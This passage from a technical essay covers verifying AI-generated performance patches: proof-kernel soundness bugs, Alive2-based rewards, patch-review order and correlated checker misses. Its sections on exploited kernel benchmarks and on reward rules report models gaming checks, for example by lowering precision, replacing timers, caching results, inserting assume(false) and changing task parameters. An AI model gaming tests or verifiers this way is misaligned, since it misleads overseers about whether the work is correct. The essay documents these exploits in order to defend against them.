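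Unverified certificate checkers can have bugs too. The widely used drat-trim read the number −010 as octal, which made it −8. Given the two conditions "x8 is true" and "x10 is false", with the second written as −010, it read the second as "x8 is false" and accepted a proof that no solution exists.

### Small proof kernels

Proof assistants such as Lean rely on a kernel, a small core program that checks every proof, however the author produced it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets someone prove the statement False. Every other statement then follows, including "patch B is equivalent to the reference".

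Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in 2026, and AI systems helped find most of them. The July release notes of Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding one, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Days later, Ramana Kumar exploited another to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. According to the extracts in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced it with AI assistance, and the developers published a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. Lean's September notes describe three more bugs that made it possible to prove False. OpenAI's internal models found all three, two in the kernel and one in the software that runs it.

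A second kernel written by other people gives some protection, because a false proof then has to pass both. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, did not have the bug that Kumar used. But it had a different bug at the time, and according to Lean's notes on the fix, Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both bugs. Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the bugs that OpenAI's models found.

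Only deliberately constructed input triggers the three September bugs, so they are a danger to a project that accepts patches and proofs from strangers or AI agents, but not to someone who checks only proofs they wrote in good faith.

Some proofs also rely on code outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short false proof that Lean marked as correct because of an error in a library function for cutting up strings. Lean's command `native_decide` lets a proof use the result of compiled code, which adds the whole compiler to the trusted computing base. Maintainers who accept proofs from others should forbid `native_decide`.

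Even a sound kernel checks only the statement it is given. Ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. A later test, described on kirancodes.me, found two bugs. One let an attacker block the program, and the specification did not rule this out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs.

No checker can eliminate its trusted computing base, so every verdict should come with a list of what it depends on. LARK, which verifies GPU kernels in Lean, supplies such a list with each result. According to Zhang and colleagues, the list includes the model of the GPU, the use of exact arithmetic, Lean itself, and the translation of the PyTorch reference into Lean. AI agents wrote that translation, and no proof covers it, so the researchers tested it against PyTorch.

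### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the task is to speed up code, the reward can combine a checker's verdict with a measure of speed.

A checker that wrongly accepts a patch lets one faulty patch through, but when the checker is used as a training reward, the same error makes the model more likely to write patches of that kind.

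Fang, Kang and colleagues, in *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026), used Alive2 to train a small model, Qwen-3B, to optimise functions in LLVM IR. The examples to imitate came from `instcombine`, an LLVM pass that simplifies short sequences of instructions. They kept only functions for which Alive2 had proved the pass's output correct. The reward for each answer was

> r = t · (1 + a · (1 + m)) + b

where

- t is 1 if the answer has the required format, otherwise 0
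- a is 1 if Alive2 proves the new code correct, otherwise 0
- m is 1 if the code is identical to the output of `instcombine`, otherwise 0
- b, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the code is to that output

With made-up similarity scores, the rewards look like this:

| Answer | t | a | m | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the output of `instcombine` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Different, but proved correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
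| One wrong instruction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Code earns at least 2 if Alive2 proves it correct and less than 2 otherwise. The reward includes partial credit for similarity because the untrained model rarely wrote useful code that passed. If all its failures had earned the same reward, there would have been little signal to learn from in training.

But this formula also pays at least 2 for returning the input unchanged, which is correct and useless. The last stage of training therefore used a different reward. With u as the old running time divided by the new one,

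> r = 0 if Alive2 has not proved the code correct or u ≤ 1
>
> r = min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1))^γ otherwise

The limit U is a speedup that `instcombine` exceeds on only a fifth of the training functions, and γ is a number above 1 that favours larger gains. Similarity no longer counts towards the reward. Any speedup above U, even an implausibly large one, earns the same reward as U.

The trained model produced provably correct code for 89.9% of 4,386 test functions, and only 1.5% were copies of the input. Before training, 73.2% were provably correct, but 56.8% were copies. If Alive2 did not prove an answer correct, Fang and colleagues kept the original function, so a failure meant only that the function was not sped up.

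On average, the result was 2.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine` itself. These speedups come from adding up LLVM's estimate for each instruction, not from timing the programs. The 89.9% also applies to short functions that Alive2 can handle, because the researchers chose the test functions the same way as the training functions.

An earlier system, *LLM-Vectorizer*, rewrote loops to process several numbers at once, and Alive2 verified 38% of its attempts. Its task was harder, so the gap between 38% and 90% doesn't measure how much training with Alive2 helps.

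### Does a sound check make trust in the model unnecessary?

Fang and colleagues point out that a system can always return the old code if it can't prove the new code correct, and conclude that "the LLM need no longer be trusted". If a checker never accepts a wrong patch, even the fastest of a million accepted patches is correct, however much the model is trained.

The opposing view is that a model trained against the check will learn to exploit whatever it misses. According to *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes a model trained to speed up GPU code, developers cannot anticipate these exploits and discover them only during training. Faulty patches have an advantage in this training because a program that skips part of its work is usually faster.

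Suppose that one candidate patch in a thousand is wrong, gets past the checker, and runs faster than any correct patch. The chance that the fastest accepted patch out of 1,000 candidates is wrong is then

> 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so an error rate that looks harmless for single patches can be very harmful after a search.

This could happen with Alive2 in the tag comparison. Suppose Alive2's loop bound covers only tags of up to 32 bytes, and the reward is the measured speed on tags of 8,192 bytes. Patch A takes 1,024 steps. A version of patch E that ignores everything after byte 32 takes four steps. Alive2 would accept both, and the faulty patch would appear 256 times as fast as the correct one.

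The two views are compatible because the first applies to a check without gaps and the second to a check with some. Fang and colleagues found a couple of test functions that Alive2 was wrong about, and they suspect the cause is its handling of loops. The model had little incentive to exploit this, because its reward used an estimate that counts each instruction once, however often a loop runs it. A reward based on measured running times would make the incentive much stronger.

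### Exploited kernel benchmarks

Work on GPU kernels provides the most evidence on what models do when a program scores the speed of their code. The checks in this work were mostly tests with a tolerance, which are much weaker than proofs.

An extreme case is an apparent speedup of 104.89 times, which Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes. An AI agent wrote a kernel that used more memory than the processor allows and returned meaningless numbers. The task ended with softmax over 16,384 values, which produces fractions that add up to 1, so a typical correct output was

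> 1 / 16,384 ≈ 0.00006

The test allowed an error of 0.001, about 16 times as large, so even a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. Wafer's team noticed the problem because the kernel seemed impossibly fast, but the kernel passed their existing checks again. They then added a test that runs each kernel several times on the same input and requires identical results. The agent may simply have miscounted the memory, but in training this mistake would have earned a very large reward.

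*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes a benchmark whose checks rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The four most common exploits were:

| Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task requires | 259 |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 |
| Doing work where the timer does not record it | 100 |
| Storing correct results during the test and reusing them while the timer runs | 67 |

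An equivalence proof would not have stopped most of these. A proof over exact real numbers does not cover precision, so the 259 kernels in the first row would pass if they were otherwise correct. The 234 submissions in the next two rows interfere with the timer, which they can do while returning the right answer.

Some exploits produce code that is equivalent to the reference. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that copied the reference instead of writing a kernel, and *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that call the original operation. These are harmless as patches, but they should earn no reward because they are no faster.

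Other performance tasks show the same pattern. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined models' solutions to GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software. They classed 30% as exploits, and 18% of all attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. Those models are more than a year old, so the rates may differ for current models.

Models also exploit formal verifiers. Philipp cites a system for writing verified Rust code whose model learned to insert `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier treat a false statement as true. Any statement can be proved from a false one, so the proof succeeds. The model could change what the verifier had to prove, so it didn't need a bug in the solver. Blocking this exploit might not stop a stronger model, since AI systems have already found kernel bugs when asked to look for them.

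The evidence supports one claim by Fang and colleagues, that a sound proof about a fixed statement protects against a model that searches for faults. But a training reward also depends on the timer, the tolerance, the allowed inputs and the program that reports the verdict, and models have exploited most of these.

### Rules for using verdicts as a reward

**The model being trained must not be able to change the reference, tests, preconditions, loop bound, tolerance or timer.** *CUDA-L1* describes a model that changed task parameters such as data sizes. If a model can reduce the allowed lengths to `n <= 32`, it can make the shortened tag comparison correct by definition.

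Telling the model not to touch these things is not enough. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the generated kernel cannot reach. Philipp's system blocked agents from editing specifications after a review. Planted attacks on this protection exposed six gaps in the tools and procedures that enforced the rules, but none in the verified checkers. The protected files should therefore be on a system where the model has no write permission.

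**A verdict of "unknown" should earn nothing.** Suppose "equivalent" earns 1, "unknown" earns 0.5 and "not equivalent" earns 0. A model can then raise the reward for a wrong patch from 0 to 0.5 by adding arithmetic that makes the solver time out. If "unknown" also earns 0, causing a timeout doesn't raise the reward.

The rule also gives no reward to correct patches that the solver cannot prove, so the model will learn to avoid cases that are slow to prove, such as wide divisions, even where they would help. That seems acceptable if the project keeps the old code after an undecided check anyway. The early stages of LLM-VeriOpt break the rule by giving unproved code partial credit. The risk is limited because the final stage rewards only proved code, and the system never uses unproved code.

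Someone should audit a sample of the accepted patches and keep the results out of the reward. The audit should use a different kind of check, since repeating the same one would repeat its errors. It could use differential fuzzing with very long inputs if Alive2 supplies the reward, or a solver if tests do.

The sample size follows from the same calculation as for random tests. If 1% of the accepted patches are faulty, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty patch. If the audit detects only half of the faulty patches it examines, it needs a sample of about 600 for the same chance of finding one.

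*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and a fairer speed baseline, then used two language models to review the code of the accepted kernels. The audit still uncovered six confirmed exploits. A reviewing model should come from a different family than the model in training, because related models may miss the same faults.

When an audit finds an exploit, the developers should repair the check and go back to a version of the model that predates the exploit. If they add the audit's test to the reward, the model can learn to pass it, so the next audit needs a new test.

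## Deciding on a patch: order of checks, cost and undecided results

A project that receives performance patches has to decide which checks to run, in what order, and what to do when the results are inconclusive. One failed check is enough to reject a patch, so running the quickest checks first saves most of the work on faulty patches.

Before any of these checks, someone should measure how much the patch speeds up the whole program. If a function takes up 10% of the running time, making it twice as fast saves 5% of the total, which may not justify a week of proof work. In the 17 applications that Ye and colleagues optimised, the rewritten functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the applications themselves ran only 1.12 times as fast. Noise can produce a gain of that size. Ye and colleagues cite a study that timed 500 pairs of identical programs and measured an average speedup of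 1.12 times. They therefore ran the two versions in nine pairs, alternating which went first, and compared the medians.

### The order of checks

1. Read the list of changed files and new calls, and question anything that the speed-up does not need, such as an edit to a build script. This takes minutes and removes most ways of depending on the environment.
2. Fuzz both versions for an hour or a night, with inputs that nearly match and with sizes around every constant in the patch. This finds most honest mistakes and supplies an input that anyone can run.
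3. Run a bounded proof, such as Alive2's, to cover the rare values that fuzzing misses.
4. If the input size has no fixed limit, look for a proof by induction.
5. If the code handles secrets, check the leakage traces of the compiled program, for each compiler and processor that the project supports.
6. Confirm that the file users will install comes from the code that passed.

The best order depends on how often each check rejects a patch as well as on its cost. Suppose check 1 costs c₁ and rejects a share q₁ of all patches, and check 2 costs c₂ and rejects a share q₂. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)·c₂ per patch on average, which is the cheaper order if

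> c₁ / q₁ < c₂ / q₂

For a short function on integers, it can make sense to run Alive2 before fuzzing, since its median refutation took a tenth of a second in the tests by Liao and colleagues. If a patch passes every check, the total time is the same in any order. If the patch is changed during checking, the new version has to start again from the first check.

### Which check catches which patch

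| Check | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and new calls | Passes | Caught only if someone questions the constant | Caught only if someone knows that stopping early leaks | Caught | Caught only if someone questions the 4,096 |
| Differential fuzzing | Passes | Caught only if the fuzzer copies constants from comparisons | Missed | Caught only if the processor has AVX-512 | Caught only if the tags exceed 4,096 bytes |
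| Alive2 | Passes | Caught only if the loop bound covers 8-byte tags | Missed | Caught | Caught only if the loop bound exceeds 4,096 |
| Relational proof for every n | Passes | Caught | Missed | Caught only if the processor feature is an input | Caught only if the precondition allows n above 4,096 |
| Leakage traces | Passes | Missed | Caught only if some test secrets nearly match `b` | Missed | Missed |
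| Installed file against source | Passes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A solver finds the fixed value easily, but Alive2 can still miss patch B because the value is eight bytes long and a low loop bound may cover only shorter tags.

Alive2 catches patch D even on a computer without AVX-512, because it rejects the new call to `cpu_has_avx512`.

The leakage check misses patch B although the patch branches on a tag. That tag is `b`, which arrived with the message, so the branch reveals only what the attacker already knows. If a caller swapped the two tags, the same branch would depend on the secret and the check would report it.

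Comparing the installed file with the source code exposes none of the four faulty patches, because their faults are in the source and the compiler translates them faithfully. This check is meant to catch attacks like the one on xz. The table has no row for the GPU-kernel checkers because the tag comparison is not a GPU program.

For this function, two of the checks would be enough. A relational proof with the processor feature as an input and no limit on n stops patches B, D and E, and a leakage check stops patch C. The other checks are still worth running because they take less effort and work on code for which nobody can find a proof.

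### What makes a proof expensive

Five features of a patch account for most of the cost of checking it:

| Cause | How it grows | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | Twenty separate if-statements allow about a million combinations | Check the two sides of an important branch separately |
| Nested loops | A bound of 17 needs 17 copies of a single loop body, but 4,913 for three nested loops | Fix the sizes or use induction |
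| Memory aliasing | Ten pointers can share memory blocks in 115,975 ways | State which blocks must not overlap, then check the callers |
| Nonlinear arithmetic | Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 one-bit products, and two 64-bit numbers take 4,096 | Look for errors at a small width, then seek an algebraic proof |
| Calls | If each function calls the next one twice, inlining ten levels makes 1,024 copies of the last | Prove the called functions equivalent first, then treat both versions as the same unknown function |

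Alive2 uses a single formula to cover a million paths without listing each one, but the solver may still have to reason about many of them. Liao and colleagues attribute the timeouts they saw to the arithmetic and to Alive2 encoding both functions whole instead of dividing the question into parts. A result at a small width proves nothing about larger ones. If a patch works at several widths, Alive2 needs a separate run for each combination of widths.

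### Splitting a patch into small steps

Because equivalence carries over from one version to the next, an author can submit a large patch as a chain of small ones, and the reviewer can check each step alone. Patch A splits into three:

1. Handle eight bytes in each iteration, one after another.
2. Give each of the eight positions its own accumulator, and OR the eight together at the end.
3. Store the eight accumulators side by side in one 64-bit number, so that one XOR and one OR do the work of eight.

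The first step is ordinary loop unrolling, for which HEC has a rule. The second only changes the order of the ORs. For the third, the invariant is that each byte of the 64-bit number equals one of the accumulators. The versions in between can be slow, since nobody will use them.

Suppose that checking one change takes a second and that each further change in the same patch doubles the time. Checking 30 changes together then takes 2²⁹ seconds, or about 17 years, while checking them one at a time takes 30 seconds. Real checking times grow less regularly, but Liao and colleagues measured a large saving from splitting up each proof. Their tool, Trivet, divides a proof into cases according to where undefined behaviour can occur, settles the routine cases and leaves the rest to a language model. On the changes that both methods settled, this took 76% less time on average and cost 88% less than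 giving the model the whole proof. Trivet also produced 26 proofs that the whole-proof method did not.

Splitting a patch into steps also narrows down an undecided result. If nine of ten steps pass and one times out, the reviewer knows which lines to examine.

Every step has to use the same preconditions. If one step assumes `n <= 4096`, the whole chain holds only for those lengths. Tolerances add up along the chain, so ten steps that each stay within 0.01 can move a result by 0.1.

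Some patches can't be split this way. For example, if a patch replaces a list with an array, every function that touches the data has to change at once. Ye and colleagues suggest comparing whole modules in this case. Each function that outside code can call must still match its old version, but internal functions may change freely. If outside code can see the new data layout, the old and new results are no longer literally equal, so someone has to define which new value corresponds to which old one.

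Changing an interface, for example by adding an argument, forces all callers to change in the same step. The author can often avoid this by keeping the old function as a thin wrapper around the new one.

Concurrent code is harder to check because, when other threads can read the data while a function is still running, comparing the function's final results is not enough. Two threads that take ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and the check has to cover everything callers could observe in any of them.

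### When the verdict is "unknown"

The share of undecided patches depends heavily on the code. When Fang and colleagues tested their trained model on 4,386 short functions, Alive2 refuted 5.4% of its answers, found 3.0% to be invalid code and left only 1.5% undecided. On a whole application such as SQLite, Alive2 left most pairs of functions undecided.

The simplest policy for an undecided result is to reject the patch. The old code already works, so the project loses only the speed gain, which is often small. Rejection is the right default, but it favours patches that are easy to prove correct over those that give the largest speed gain.

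A second possibility is to ask the patch's author for smaller steps or a proof, which has become a reasonable request. Liao and colleagues ran Trivet with GPT-5.5 on the ten correct changes that Alive2 could not settle in two hours, and it proved each one in 21 minutes or less. Trivet sensibly looks for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, since a failed proof attempt may mean that the patch is wrong or just that it is hard to prove. Maintainers should check a submitted proof in a fresh copy of the repository, as Ye and colleagues do, so that the author's files cannot alter the reference or add assumptions.

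Human review is the usual fallback, and it works best when the reviewer looks for the cause of the timeout. For example, a reviewer who finds a 128-bit multiplication in a tag comparison can ask why it is there. If the patch's author may be hostile, the reviewer should not change "unknown" to "equivalent" on the basis of reading the code.

A language model's opinion should not be enough to accept a patch. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) proposed training models on a verifier's past results to predict the verdict where the verifier failed. Ye and colleagues cite a later system that combined a bounded checker with a language model as judge and had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

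### Guards that fall back to the reference

A guard like the one that Ye and colleagues describe limits the patch to inputs for which a proof exists:

```c
int guarded(a, b, n) {
    if (n == 16) return patch(a, b, n);
    return ref(a, b, n);
}
```

With this guard, Alive2's proof of patch A for 16-byte tags is enough, because the program now enforces the proof's bound. The guard adds time to every call. Testing whether n is 16 adds almost none, but testing whether a list is sorted requires reading the whole list. The guard gives no protection if another thread can change the input after the test.

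A guard can also check the result. Patches B, D and E go wrong only by accepting bad tags, so confirming every acceptance with the reference blocks all three:

```c
return patch(a, b, n) && ref(a, b, n);
```

A rejected tag needs only the fast comparison, and an accepted one needs both. This helps a server that receives many forged messages but slows down one whose messages are mostly genuine. It doesn't repair patch C, which still leaks through its running time.

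Chain of Verification, a system presented at the CGO compiler conference in February 2026, builds such checks into a compiler. A language model rewrites loops to use vector instructions, and each rewrite goes through these stages:

1. The compiler checks the syntax.
2. It runs both versions on sample data and compares checksums of the results.
3. It tries to prove them equivalent with tools such as Alive2.
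4. If the proof attempt reaches no verdict, the compiler keeps the new loop but adds code that verifies it while the program runs.

The last stage matters because many vectorised loops remain unproved, including most of those in *LLM Vectorizer* (2025), which also used the TSVC collection of test loops. To reduce the delay, Chain of Verification runs its checks in parallel and in batches. On the 151 TSVC loops, it extended vectorisation coverage by 13.9% over LLVM and 10.6% over GCC at their `-O3` optimisation level. In three realistic applications, it also vectorised loops that `-O3` had not vectorised.

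Running checks in parallel shortens the wait but not the total work. If the check repeats the old calculation, the program uses more processor time than before, even if it finishes sooner. The method saves both waiting time and processor time when checking an answer takes less work than finding it, as with sorting.

### Running both versions side by side

A project can also run the patch on real requests for a trial period while users still receive the reference's answers. Amazon Web Services did this when it replaced the engine that decides who may access customers' data. Its developers wrote the new engine in the verification language Dafny and translated it to Java. According to *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, they compared it with real behaviour on 10¹⁵ production samples before deployment. Rungta (2024), in *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*, adds that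 the comparison took months. Even with the proofs, the developers needed this comparison to confirm that the specification matched what the old engine did.

A trial on real requests is an excellent test for honest mistakes, because real requests contain combinations that no generator's author would think of. It offers little protection against a trigger. The chance that any of 10¹⁵ random tags matches patch B's fixed value is about 1 in 18,000, and a saboteur will wait until the trial is over, because an attack during it would fail and reveal the trigger.

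The trial uses processor time for both versions, though a project can reduce this by comparing only a sample of requests. The patched version also must not send messages or write files a second time.

### A queue of 1,000 patches

Meta (2026) describes AI agents that turn performance improvements into pull requests ready for review, and reports that automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to 30 minutes. This does not make review itself faster, so the queue of pull requests waiting for review grows.

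Suppose that 1,000 patches arrive, of which 50 contain honest mistakes and 10 contain sabotage. The numbers in this table are invented, but not implausible:

| | Correct | Mistake | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 940 | 50 | 10 |
| Left after the scope check | 920 | 45 | 8 |
| Left after fuzzing | 920 | 9 | 6 |
| Refuted by the bounded proof | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Proved within the loop bound | 600 | 1 | 1 |
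| Undecided | 320 | 2 | 4 |

If the project merges only the proved patches, it accepts 602, two of them harmful. If it also merges the undecided ones, it accepts 928, eight of them harmful. The policy on undecided results therefore matters more here than any improvement to the fuzzer would. The two harmful proved patches fail only beyond the loop bound, so a guard on the input size would prevent both failures.

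Rejecting every undecided patch discards 320 correct ones. Reviewing all 326 by hand, at an hour each, would take one person about eight working weeks. Guards and requests for smaller steps save some of the correct patches without that work.

Such a project should not judge its checks by how rarely it has to withdraw a patch. *ECO*, by Lin, Maas and colleagues, describes a system that optimises code across Google's data centres, and 99.5% of the changes the system submitted caused no rollback. That is a good result for reliability, but a rollback happens only after someone notices a problem, and nobody would notice the problem in patch B until an attacker used it.

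### Why miss rates cannot be multiplied

If fuzzing misses 10% of faulty patches and a second check also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that the two together miss 1%. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show when this is wrong. Let m₁(i) and m₂(i) be the probabilities that checks 1 and 2 miss fault i, and let m₁ and m₂ be their averages over all faults. Even if the checks run independently,

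> P(both miss) = m₁ · m₂ + Cov(m₁(i), m₂(i))

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the faults that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that nine faults in ten are easy and one is hard, and that a check misses 1% of the easy ones and 91% of the hard ones. It then misses 10% overall. Running it twice with fresh random inputs misses

> 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3%

instead of 1%. A third run brings this down only to 7.5%.

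A different kind of check can do better than multiplication predicts. Suppose the second one finds every hard fault but misses one easy fault in nine, which also makes 10% overall. The two together miss

> 0.9 × 0.01 × 1/9 = 0.1%

because each is strong where the other is weak.

Checks that look different can still miss the same errors. With libFuzzer's default limit on input length and a low loop bound in Alive2, both checks cover only short inputs, so both miss the error in patch E.

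Different language models also make the same mistakes. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI agents write the same missile-interception program many times, using 23 models and three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first test on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same mistake of computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has radius 13 and the second has radius 5.

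A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Votes among three and five programs achieved 43% and 44%, respectively, of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. Both studies tested models as programmers, not as reviewers, but a project that asks three models to review a patch should expect their mistakes to overlap to a similar degree.

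Even a correct average is misleading for sabotage, because a saboteur can look for a fault i for which m₁(i) and m₂(i) are both close to 1. The timing leak in patch C is such a fault for a project that relies on fuzzing and Alive2, because both always miss it. Adding a leakage check would help this project more than a better fuzzer would, even if the leakage check found fewer faults overall.
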